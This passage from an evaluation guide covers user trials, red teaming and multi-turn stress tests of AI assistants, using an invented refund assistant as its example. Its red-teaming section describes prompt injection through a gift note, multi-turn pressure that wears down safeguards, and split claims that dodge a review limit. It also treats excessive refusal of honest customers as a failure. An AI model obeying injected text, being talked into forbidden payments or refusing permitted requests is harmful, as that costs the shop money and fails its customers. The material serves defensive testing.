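Paying participants can be fairly cheap. Bean and colleagues paid £2.25 per person, or about £2,900 for the 1,298 people in the final sample. Yan paid $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. The preparation probably costs more, since Bean and colleagues needed seven experienced doctors and three pilot studies. They also had to replace 98 participants after a technical fault stopped the chatbots from replying.

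A small trial can find serious problems but can't measure modest improvements. Suppose 16 of 20 people get the right refund with a new version of the assistant and 12 of 20 with the old one. The new version appears to be 20 percentage points better, but the 95% interval runs from about 8 points worse to 44 points better. The shop would need about 290 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80%. But if four of the first five participants can't find the cancel button, the shop can fix it without waiting for more data.

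As with repeated trials of one scenario, giving each person more tasks helps less than recruiting more people. Hossain and colleagues collected 960 decisions from only 80 participants, so their analysis accounted for differences between people.

### The ethics of seeded errors

Seeded errors involve some deception, because people who know what to look for will look harder. Anthropic's testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Approving the dangerous command had no effect, since only the text on the screen had changed. Yan's simulation had no access to real accounts, and Bean and colleagues used invented patients to limit the risk to participants.

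An ethics committee at Oxford approved the medical study. Yan worked without an institution and reported having no access to a review board. Most shops would be in the same position, so they should at least ask someone outside the project to check the plan. They should also tell participants afterwards which answers were false, especially if someone might act on one.

Real customers shouldn't receive seeded errors, because a person who believes a false refusal may lose money. Testing employees at work is easier to justify if they know the queue sometimes contains fake claims and that managers won't use the results to punish individuals. The payment system must also block every fake claim, including those an employee approves.

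## Red teaming

Red teamers, unlike participants in a user trial, deliberately try to make the product break its rules so that the developers can fix weaknesses before someone exploits them. The name comes from war games. As Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) explain in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in 1812 in which red pieces represented the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified systems.

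*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what Microsoft's red team has learned from this work. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the software security nonprofit OWASP, divides red teaming into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The attack surface is every point where an outsider can reach or influence the product.

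### Agreeing on the harm, the attacker and the rules

The team first names a harm and someone who might cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm, because a team that starts from a list of tricks may find weaknesses that don't matter. For the invented refund assistant, the obvious harm is that the shop pays money it doesn't owe. The most likely attacker is a customer with a genuine order and no technical skills. Another harm is that a stranger learns where a customer lives.

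Ordinary users can also trigger failures by accident. Microsoft's red team plays these users as well as attackers, and in one operation it tested how a chatbot responded to someone in distress.

Next, the team settles what it may see and do. Using only the customer's chat window imitates a real attacker well, but a team that can also read the assistant's instructions will probably find more weaknesses in the same time. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it showed government testers the scores its classifiers (filters that detect dangerous content) gave to each attempt, which helped them refine their attacks. The rules also list the systems that are off limits, and the team needs the owner's permission to attack the rest. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models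 for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, but left those models alone when they got no reply.

The team must also agree on what counts as a guardrail violation, which occurs when the product releases something it should withhold or withholds something it should give. Suppose the refund assistant promises $60 to a customer on day 45 but never sends the money. The attacker will call this a success but the developers may not, so the shop should decide beforehand whether it counts as a violation.

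### Kinds of attack

The simplest attack is a misleading request. The attacker lies about the facts, claims an authority she doesn't have or makes the request part of a story. For example, she might say that an employee has already approved her $180 refund. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and real attackers have little reason to choose the harder method.

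In a prompt injection, hostile text reaches the product through something it reads. A language model receives its instructions, the customer's messages and any documents as one body of text, so it can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction by mistake. An attacker could hide such a sentence in an order's gift note, which the assistant reads when it looks up the order. The customer in the chat may know nothing about it. To find these routes, the team lists everything the assistant reads and who can write to each item.

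Attackers can also build pressure over many turns. They might get the assistant to agree that the shop sometimes makes exceptions, then that this customer has been unlucky, until a forbidden refund seems to follow from what it has already said. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the OWASP manual, describes a technique in which the attacker keeps directing a model back to its own earlier answers until its safeguards weaken. Testers can't find this weakness by sending single messages. Ordinary users can also weaken a product's safeguards over a long conversation without meaning to.

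Some attacks barely involve the model. In one of Microsoft's operations, the weakness was an outdated component in a video-processing application. In the refund assistant, the flaw might be in its rules. A customer with a $180 coffee machine could ask for $90 back, and later ask for the other $90. The assistant would follow its instructions both times, but no employee would see the claim because each refund is under the $100 limit.

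### Recording findings and judging severity

The team saves the transcript, the outcome, and the product's version and settings for every attempt. It keeps failed attempts too, because it needs them to calculate how often an attack succeeds. When an attack works, the team repeats it from a clean start to see whether it works every time or only once in fifty tries.

The team then ranks its findings. Adobe's severity scale, which depends on whether users can notice an error and recover, is little help here because the user wanted the error. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a method that Scale, which tests models for AI developers, uses for cybersecurity. Graders score the request first, without seeing the response, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then score the response by how much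 the user would still have to supply to cause harm.

The two scores together determine the severity. A working program that scans for security holes is a medium finding if the user asked the model to check her own code and a critical one if she named a target. Graders also judge the conversation as a whole, since an attacker can split a job into pieces that each look harmless.

The shop could adapt the method like this:

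| What the customer asked for | What the assistant did | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A refund she is owed | Refused | Excessive refusal |
| $60 for her own kettle, five days late | Paid | Medium |
| $180 in two halves, to avoid the employee | Paid both | High |
| A refund for a stranger's order, paid to her own card | Paid | Critical |
| A refund for a stranger's order, paid to her own card | Refused, but revealed the stranger's address | Critical |

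A grader who checked only the payments would miss the last row.

### Repair and retest

The developers can stop split claims, whatever the customer says, with a few lines of code that add up all refunds on an order and send any total over $100 to an employee. They could instead tell the assistant to watch for customers who split their claims, but an attacker may be able to talk a model out of its instructions.

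The team then repeats the original attack, tries variations on it, and checks that the repair hasn't blocked honest customers. For instance, someone who returns two $40 mugs from one order should still get both refunds without waiting for an employee. According to NeuralTrust, the draft OWASP manual also pairs each confirmed attack with a way to detect it in live use, and adds the attack to the tests developers run after later changes.

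One round of red teaming is seldom enough, so Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeatedly breaking and fixing the product. They don't expect the work ever to be complete, but aim to make an attack more trouble than it is worth. Few people would spend three hours arguing with a chatbot to get $60, though they might use a program to do it.

### Refusing too much

A product that refuses everything can pass a red team test that counts only harmful outputs, just as it can pass a one-sided set of scenarios.

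In September 2026, Scale tested six models with 1,849 human-written prompts about cyber misuse. Each prompt was a single message, and the set covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A model grader recorded a violation when a response was designed for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, a model that anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

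A model that refused all 1,849 prompts would have scored 0%. Oathout and colleagues therefore also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They note that most people who ask for help with cybersecurity are developers, students and defenders, and that an attacker who is refused can turn to a more permissive model. To test a model's judgement, they phrase requests about the same topic in four ways and check whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk increases.

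The shop could do this with refunds to a different card:

| Request | Right response |
|---|---|
| A customer asks what happens if her card has expired | Explain the procedure |
| A customer who has confirmed her identity wants the refund on her replacement card | Follow the procedure |
| A customer who can't confirm the email address on the order wants the refund on a new card | Ask for other proof |
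| Someone wants the refund for a stranger's order on her own card | Refuse |

Suppose a stricter version of the assistant cuts the share of successful attacks from 8% to 2% but raises the share of honest customers it refuses from 1% to 6%. If the shop serves 1,000 honest customers and five attackers who each try once, the change prevents 0.3 successful attacks on average and turns away 50 more honest customers. The stricter version might still be worthwhile if the attackers tried hundreds of times or stole large sums.

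### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce a violation. It means little unless the tester also states how many tries each attempt included. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, a 63% chance in 100 tries, and a 95% chance in 300. This is pass@k with the attacker's success counted as a pass. The shop needs the assistant to be right on every trial because the attacker needs only one wrong response.

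Real tries are rarely independent. An attacker learns from each refusal, which raises her chances, but the shop may block her account after five suspicious claims. It's also unclear whether a conversation of 20 messages counts as one try or 20. Testers should therefore report the limits on messages, restarts and time.

Two products with the same single-try rate can also be very different. Suppose a red team has 100 attacks. Against the first product, each attack works 1% of the time. Against the second, one attack always works and the other 99 never do. If the team tries each attack once, the attacks have a 1% success rate against both products. If it tries each attack 100 times, about 63 will work at least once against the first product, but still only one will work against the second. The second product has a single flaw that developers can look for and fix, although anyone who finds it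 first can exploit it every time.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in tests of 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average success rate for a single try hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but individual prompts' chances of success took on a much wider range of values, which affects how much an attacker gains by trying again.

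### Comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless comparisons of attack success rates to a medical study that compares three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. They argue that a comparison is meaningful only if the rates measure comparable things, including the attackers' goals, resources and number of tries, and the measurements are valid. Validity often depends on the grader. Some studies search the response for particular words, while others ask a model to judge it, and either method can identify violations differently than an expert would.

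The attacks also have to suit the product. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot, which testers should attack with requests about banking. The refund assistant might refuse 500 requests for dangerous chemistry and still refund a stranger's order.

Attack success rates are most useful for comparing two versions of a product under the same attacks. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first set of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. This is good evidence that the classifiers stopped most of those attacks. It doesn't show that the protected model is safer than another company's model with a published rate of 10%, because that company may have faced stronger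 attackers or used a broader definition of a successful attack.

### When the red team finds nothing

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that, as with ordinary trials, about 300 independent prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above 1%, at least for prompts like those in the test.

Rare failures are much harder to rule out. If a tester thinks a product's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, then 520 prompts without a failure reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces it only to about 44%. Kaur concludes that public benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. She also disagrees with critics who consider such tests nearly worthless, because for common harms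 a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure.

A skilled red team can provide stronger evidence than a fixed set of prompts, with far fewer attempts, if it breaks unsafe products much more often than safe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign would succeed against an unsafe product 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. If one campaign fails, the probability that the product is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. A fixed set of prompts might need about 4,400 clean results to lower the probability as much. But if the campaign would break safe and unsafe products equally often, its failure is not evidence that the product is safe.

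A claim such as "our red team couldn't break it" is therefore stronger evidence if the team has broken other systems. The shop could test its red team by planting a known weakness in a copy of the refund assistant, much as it plants bad claims to test its employees. Even a team that finds the planted weakness may miss attacks that use techniques invented later.

### Human and automated red teams

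In automated red teaming, one model writes an attack, reads the product's response and revises the attack, often hundreds of times. A second model usually decides whether each attempt succeeded.

Automated red teaming can now outperform people on some targets. Anthropic compared its automated system with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, in attacks on the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The comparison covered eight questions on each of three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

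Anthropic judged both sides and had not published the details when it announced the result in October 2026. The questions were also fixed in advance, so the comparison measured skill at breaking a known safeguard and didn't test whether the system would find a harm that nobody had listed. Bullwinkel and colleagues value automation because it makes testing broader, but they rely on people to decide what is worth testing and to judge harms that depend on expertise, culture or emotion. They wrote in January 2025, and models have improved greatly since then, so less of this work may now need people.

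A study of ordinary security testing suggests that people and models find partly different sets of weaknesses. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 20 matched pairs of testers, with one tester in each pair allowed to use a language model. Testers with a model found an average of 9.4 serious weaknesses, compared with 4.1 for those without. As a group, testers with a model found 104 distinct weaknesses of all kinds, while those without found 62. But 16 weaknesses, 11 of them serious, turned up only in the group without a model. An AI agent working alone found 22 weaknesses, more than the average person without a model. The study didn't involve attacks on AI products, where the balance may differ.

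An automated team also depends on the person who writes its instructions. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and found instructions that ranged from a single line to several hundred words. They then adapted instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions, gave each version to the same attacking model, and sent a total of 22,500 attacks to five models. These were the success rates:

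| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |

More precise instructions sometimes made the attacks less effective. Against one well-guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only "physical harm" and 5.3% when they named a specific danger. Feffer and colleagues suggest that the specific requests triggered the model's safeguards, while broader ones got past them.

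The researchers didn't vary the examples and definitions independently, so other differences between the five original exercises may explain part of those gaps. The attackers were all models, and human red teamers might respond to instructions differently. But the main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a leading closed model as the attacker.

Feffer and colleagues say that an attack success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions given to the red team, which may be too strong. Differences of three to seven percentage points could easily reverse the order of two products with rates of 15% and 18%, but they seem too small to explain the gap between 1% and 44% in Scale's test. Feffer and colleagues' point about coverage is harder to dispute. If the shop tells its red team to look only for improper payments, a clean report is no evidence that customers'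 addresses are safe.

### Criticism and replies

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk came close to "security theater". Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in models and neglect the people, organisations and other software around them. They also object that companies red-team a product only after building it, although the practice began as a way to question plans.

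They propose red teaming at seven stages of a product's life: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. In the first stage, the team would ask whether the product needs AI at all. Managers, lawyers and subject experts would take part as well as engineers.

Microsoft's red team has mostly tested products other than models, which partly answers the criticism that red teams look only at models. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products the team had tested were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots (AI assistants). The OWASP manual also covers applications and agents, in addition to models. However, Microsoft's figures describe only one company, and a team can test a whole app without considering whether the employee who approves its refunds is tired.

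Red teaming can be repeated over time. A guide from Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) provides for it both before and after release. Anthropic reports that its long collaboration with government testers uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations do, because the testers came to know the system well. This explanation is plausible, though the company has an interest in presenting its own programme favourably.

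Microsoft calls red teaming a first step that identifies harms, with separate work to measure and manage them. Majumdar and colleagues also want companies to pair it with other kinds of testing. The two sides disagree mainly about when the work should begin and how much the term should cover. Some of the proposed stages, such as deciding how to move users to a new system, look like ordinary good management rather than red teaming. But the criticism about timing is fair, because anyone who read the refund assistant's rules with a dishonest customer in mind could have spotted the split claim before a programmer wrote any code.

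### Correctness, consistency and recovery under attack

Red teaming is good at finding specific errors, including some that follow from the rules themselves. One reproducible attack proves that the product can fail. Red teaming shows much less about whether the assistant serves honest customers correctly, unless the team also tests for excessive refusal.

Repeated attacks also reveal inconsistency. If the assistant refuses a forbidden claim 49 times and pays it on the 50th, its average looks good, but an attacker can keep asking until it pays. Rewording a failed attack is just as useful, because a safeguard that stops one wording may miss another with the same meaning.

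A red team learns about recovery from an attack only if it keeps testing after the first attack succeeds. In the OWASP manual's persistence phase, testers check whether the damage outlasts the conversation, for example because the attacker has planted false information in an agent's memory. The shop's testers could also check whether anyone notices a bad refund, how long it takes them to notice and whether the shop can get the money back.

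Red-team results don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. If 30 of 200 attacks on the refund assistant succeed, the 15% applies only to requests designed to cause failure. It doesn't mean that 15% of customers will get a wrong refund. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that when a red team finds a harmful response, it usually doesn't know how likely that response is in normal use. To estimate its losses, the shop would also need to know how many customers try to cheat, how often they try and how much they take. Its fraud records may help, though they include only the fraud that someone noticed.

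## Multi-turn stress tests with simulated users

A customer can confuse the refund assistant without meaning to. She may ask for her money back, mention the kettle three messages later, and then decide to return the toaster instead. A multi-turn stress test puts the product through conversations like this. The user is usually simulated, because hiring people for thousands of these conversations would be slow and expensive.

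### The parts of a test

A multi-turn test of the refund assistant has five parts:

- **The simulated user** has private instructions about who the customer is, what she wants, what she knows and which details to give only when asked. It shouldn't see the conditions for success, because it might steer the conversation towards them.
- **The product** is the refund assistant.
- **The environment** is the test database and the fake payment service. It changes as the assistant acts, so a refund paid in the third message is still there in the tenth.
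- **The stopping rule** ends the conversation when the customer has finished, gives up or reaches a limit on messages.
- **The grader** checks the outcome, as in any scenario, and can also look for faults that only a whole conversation reveals, such as asking for the same order number twice.

The rule for ending a conversation can change the score. On the same set of customer-service tasks, *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) ends a conversation after 30 turns, while *MAD-OPD* (2026) allows 300 steps. A low limit fails an assistant that is correct but slow, and a high limit lets it ramble for longer than a real customer would tolerate. The shop could base its limit on how long customers stay in its existing support chats.

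Testers also have to decide what to do with conversations that crash. *MAD-OPD* leaves them out of the score and repeats the whole run if more than 10% crash. Leaving out a crash is fair when the simulated user's server goes down, but the excluded crashes include some caused by badly formed tool calls. If the refund assistant crashed that way, the customer wouldn't get her money.

### Adding stress

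The tester starts with a scenario the assistant already passes and makes the conversation harder:

| Stress | What the simulated customer does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Late detail | Asks for "a refund" and names the kettle only when asked | No payment until the item is clear, then $60 for the kettle |
| Changed mind | Asks to return the toaster, then chooses the kettle before the assistant pays | One refund, for the kettle |
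| Contradiction | Says she bought the kettle last week, though the order is 45 days old | The assistant follows the order record and explains why |
| Interruption | Asks about another parcel halfway through | The assistant answers, then finishes the refund |
| Length | Discusses other orders for 40 messages before asking | The same result as in a short conversation |

Each stressful conversation needs a plain version for comparison. If an assistant handling refunds passes 95% of trials when the simulated customer puts everything in one message and 70% when she gives the details one at a time, spreading out the details probably caused the drop. A tester who sees only the 70% can't tell whether the assistant has trouble with multi-turn conversations or with refunds in general. It also helps to add one stress at a time before combining them.

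A fixed script is easier to repeat than a simulated user, but it can't respond to what the assistant says. If the assistant asks for an email address and the script's next line is about a parcel, the conversation now contains an unplanned interruption. A compromise is to fix the facts the customer will reveal and let a model choose when to reveal them.

### τ-bench and its successors

The best-known tests of this kind are the τ-bench family. In the original 2024 version, each task gives the simulated user an identity and a goal, and gives the agent a database, tools and a policy to follow. According to *CAST* (2026), the retail part has 115 tasks in a shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. The airline part has 50 tasks and 13 tools. A variant, τ-trait, gives the simulated users different personalities.

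In the original tests, only the agent could act on the system. τ²-bench, released in 2025, added telecom support tasks in which the simulated customer also has tools. For example, an agent fixing a phone may have to ask the customer to turn off airplane mode, and the fix works only if the customer does it.

τ³-bench followed in March 2026. Its banking tasks, described in *τ-Knowledge* (2026), require the agent to find the bank's procedures in a large collection of documents, which also reveal some of the tools it can use. Another addition, *τ-Voice*, tests agents that listen and speak at the same time.

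Scores on the older tasks have risen greatly since GPT-4o's 61% in retail and 35% in airline in 2024. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, tested GPT-5.5 on the newer version with seven different models playing the customer:

| Tasks | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom (114) | 83.3% | 96.5% |
| Airline (50) | 64.0% | 92.0% |
| Retail (114) | 58.8% | 88.6% |
| Banking (97) | 41.2% | 45.8% |

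Part of the rise since 2024 may come from corrections to faulty tasks. With the best simulated users, the first three sets leave little room for improvement, so they may no longer separate leading models well. Banking is still hard. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3.

Customers notice speed and consistency as well as accuracy. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, found that some models took nine times as long as others to reach similar accuracy on the banking tasks. Some lower-scoring models were also much more consistent across repeated trials.

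### The split-instruction experiment

τ-bench shows how often an agent succeeds in a conversation, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the conversation itself. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured this by giving models the same task in one message and in several. The paper, from Microsoft and Salesforce researchers, later won a best-paper award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

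One stress test splits instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one of the original maths problems, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and supplies the numbers in later messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours, but the right answer is five.

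A model split each instruction into pieces and reworded them. To check that no information was lost, the researchers gave models all the pieces together, both in order and shuffled. They dropped an instruction if performance on either version fell below 80% of performance on the original. Two researchers then reviewed every remaining instruction.

In each conversation, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It could see all the pieces and the conversation so far, and it revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fitted best. The model under test wasn't told that more information was coming. A grader scored each full answer the model proposed, and the conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out.

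The researchers used five types of conversation:

| Type | What the model receives | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | Baseline |
| Concat | All the pieces as a list in one message | Shows whether the rewording does any harm |
| Sharded | One piece at a time | Shows the effect of spreading out the information |
| Recap | One piece at a time, then a message repeating them all | Tests a reminder at the end |
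| Snowball | One new piece per message, with all the earlier ones repeated | Tests constant reminders |

The main experiment compared the first three types across 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six tasks were writing Python code, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving elementary maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. With about 100 instructions per task and ten runs of each, the experiment produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

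Every model did worse on every task when the information arrived in pieces. Rewording explains little of the drop, because models' scores on the Concat version were 95.1% of their scores on the original. Scores fell even though the scoring favoured the split conversations, where a model could answer several times and keep its best score, rather than getting one attempt as it did with a single message.

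### Aptitude and unreliability

The researchers scored each run from 0 to 100, with a pass counting as 100 on the four pass-or-fail tasks. From the ten runs of an instruction they calculated three figures:

average performance = the mean of the scores

aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

Aptitude is how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. The researchers then averaged each figure over all the instructions.

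Suppose a model passes a task in all ten runs when it gets the whole task in one message, and in six of ten when it gets the task in pieces over several messages. Its average falls from 100 to 60. Its aptitude stays at 100 because its best runs still pass, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100.

In the experiments, splitting the instructions across turns reduced aptitude by an average of 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. In split conversations, a good run scored about 50 points higher than a bad run of the same instruction.

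The small loss of aptitude is weak reassurance, because on a pass-or-fail task an instruction that succeeds in only three runs out of ten still has an aptitude of 100. The models could still do most of the tasks in some runs, but in this example about seven in ten users would get a failed run. For the refund assistant, the shop should look at the average and at pass^k.

### Where the 39% comes from

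Laban and colleagues describe the loss in two ways. Their introduction says that performance fell from 90% to 65%, a drop of 25 percentage points. Their abstract gives an average drop of 39%, which is relative to each model's original score. The results for GPT-4.1 show how the calculation works:

| Task | Full | Sharded | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96.6 | 72.6 | 75.2% |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 46.0 | 49.5% |
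| Tool calls | 94.7 | 62.9 | 66.4% |
| Table descriptions | 54.6 | 28.6 | 52.4% |
| Maths | 91.7 | 70.7 | 77.1% |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 13.3 | 50.2% |

The average of the last column is 61.8%, so GPT-4.1 lost 38.2%. The same calculation, averaged over all 15 models, gives a loss of 39%.

This method gives every task equal weight, so the 13-point fall on summaries counts as a bigger loss than the 32-point fall on tool calls. The 90% and 65% can't be averages over all six tasks, because no model averaged more than 79 even with the full instruction. They are closer to what the stronger models scored on the pass-or-fail tasks. For comparison, a fall from 90 to 65 is a relative drop of 28%.

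### Why the models got lost

Laban and colleagues looked for causes in the transcripts and proposed four:

- **Answering too early.** On the code and maths tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation scored an average of 30.9. Those that waited until the last fifth scored 64.4.
- **Building on wrong answers.** Models kept adding to their earlier attempts when they should have started again. By the end of a split conversation, answers on several tasks were 20% to 300% longer than those given in response to a single message. Even the correct programs were 27% longer.
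- **Neglecting the middle.** In summaries written at the eighth message, 20% of the citations were to documents from that message and only 8% to documents from the second or third.
- **Saying too much.** On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than those with the longest. Long replies may contain more guesses, which the model later treats as facts.

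The evidence for these causes is mostly correlational. The comparison of long and short replies is fairly strong because it uses runs of the same model on the same instruction. The comparison of early and late answers pools different instructions, so some of the gap may arise because models answer early on problems that look simpler than they are.

Repeating the user's information helped, but only partly. These are the average scores of two models on the four pass-or-fail tasks:

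| | Full | Concat | Sharded | Snowball | Recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

A recap at the end recovered about half the loss. This is hard to do in practice because developers can't predict which message will be the user's last. Constant reminders recovered about a third of the loss for the smaller model and less than a fifth for GPT-4o.

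The same list of facts works much better in a new conversation (Concat) than at the end of an old one (Recap), presumably because the new conversation doesn't contain the model's earlier mistakes. The researchers therefore advise users to ask for a summary of everything they have said and take it to a fresh chat. A product could do something similar automatically. For example, before paying, the refund assistant could pass a short list of confirmed facts to a new copy of the model, which would choose the order without access to the earlier guesses.

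Other remedies did little. Scores rose by about 1% when the model was warned that information would arrive gradually. Reducing the randomness in the model's choice of words made single-message answers far more consistent, but left unreliability at around 30 in split conversations. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Fragmentation and length

Most of the split conversations involved less than 8,000 tokens of text (roughly 6,000 words), so the loss had little to do with exceeding the models' context limits. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the loss appeared as soon as the researchers divided an instruction between two messages, and dividing it further made less difference. These instructions were more complicated than average, so the loss might be smaller for simpler ones.

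In translation, by contrast, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well when the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time as when they got it all at once. They could translate each new sentence almost independently, whereas in the snowball problem each new fact can change the whole answer.

A shop testing its own assistant might simulate a customer who asks about opening hours, then delivery, then a refund. This conversation has three turns but never requires the assistant to combine information from them. A better test is a customer who first says she wants a refund, then that the item was a gift, then that she paid half by voucher, because each message may change what the assistant should do.

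### What has changed with newer models

All 15 models are now old. Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Python coding improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder compares the split conversations with the Concat version, on which the older models already scored slightly lower. Against that baseline, the original drop would have been about 36%.

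Later research suggests that the problem isn't inevitable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) ran a similar experiment on systems that look up documents before they answer. Most models still did worse in conversation, but at least one kept nearly all its single-message performance. For some methods of finding documents, combining the user's messages into one request closed the gap.

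Training can help too. *Found in Conversation* (2026) taught models to wait to answer until they had the information they needed. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models in the original study, improved from 44.7% to 71.7% on split instructions. The method also worked on four other models, though each task had only about 100 instructions.

Models still often break working code when a user changes the requirements. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), a user asked six models for a program and then for changes over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost something that had worked before, and later turns rarely restored it. Requests to handle errors or accept new kinds of input did the most damage. A grader that checked only the latest request would miss these losses, so at each turn it should also repeat the checks from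 earlier turns.

These studies don't cover the leading models of late 2026, which may do much better. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* provides the code for the original experiment, so a company can run it on the model it plans to use.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

Anyone who relies on these results assumes that simulated users behave like real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer across all 165 original τ-bench tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. Both groups interacted with the same agent, built on GPT-5.2.

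The researchers combined six measures into a score from 0 to 100. Four cover user behaviour: style, how much information users give, how they express doubt, and how they react when things go badly. The other two compare how often the agent succeeds and how users rate it afterwards. Separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7, while the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

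Simulated users were too polite and too forthcoming. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. People were more likely to complain ("This is ridiculous"), while simulated users tended to quietly try another approach. The researchers identified much of this behaviour by matching words and counted it over whole conversations, so the results don't show exactly how people respond to a particular error.

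All this makes the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulated users, reaching 77.8% with some of them. A shop that tested only with one of the 77.8% simulated users might expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations but see about 36 with real customers.

Making the simulation more realistic proved difficult. Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation scored below the best general models. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This experiment used only 50 tasks, and better instructions might work.

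People also disagreed with τ-bench's grader. They rated 70.6% of the conversations it failed as successful, and 33% of those it passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement arose because tasks were faulty and because the grader can't detect a good explanation of why a request was impossible. But participants can't see the database, so the shop needs both the database check and the customer's opinion.

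### Different simulators, different speakers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing only the simulated user could move an agent's score by nearly nine percentage points. GPT-4o, as the agent, passed 67.0% of τ-bench's retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the tasks. They chose tasks on which the agent's success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to that average, but the results differed much more at individual levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with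 simulated users, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

Chance explains some of the gap on the hardest tasks. The researchers picked these tasks because the agent had failed them five times out of five, and on a few it was probably just unlucky. Chance can't easily explain the gap on the moderate tasks.

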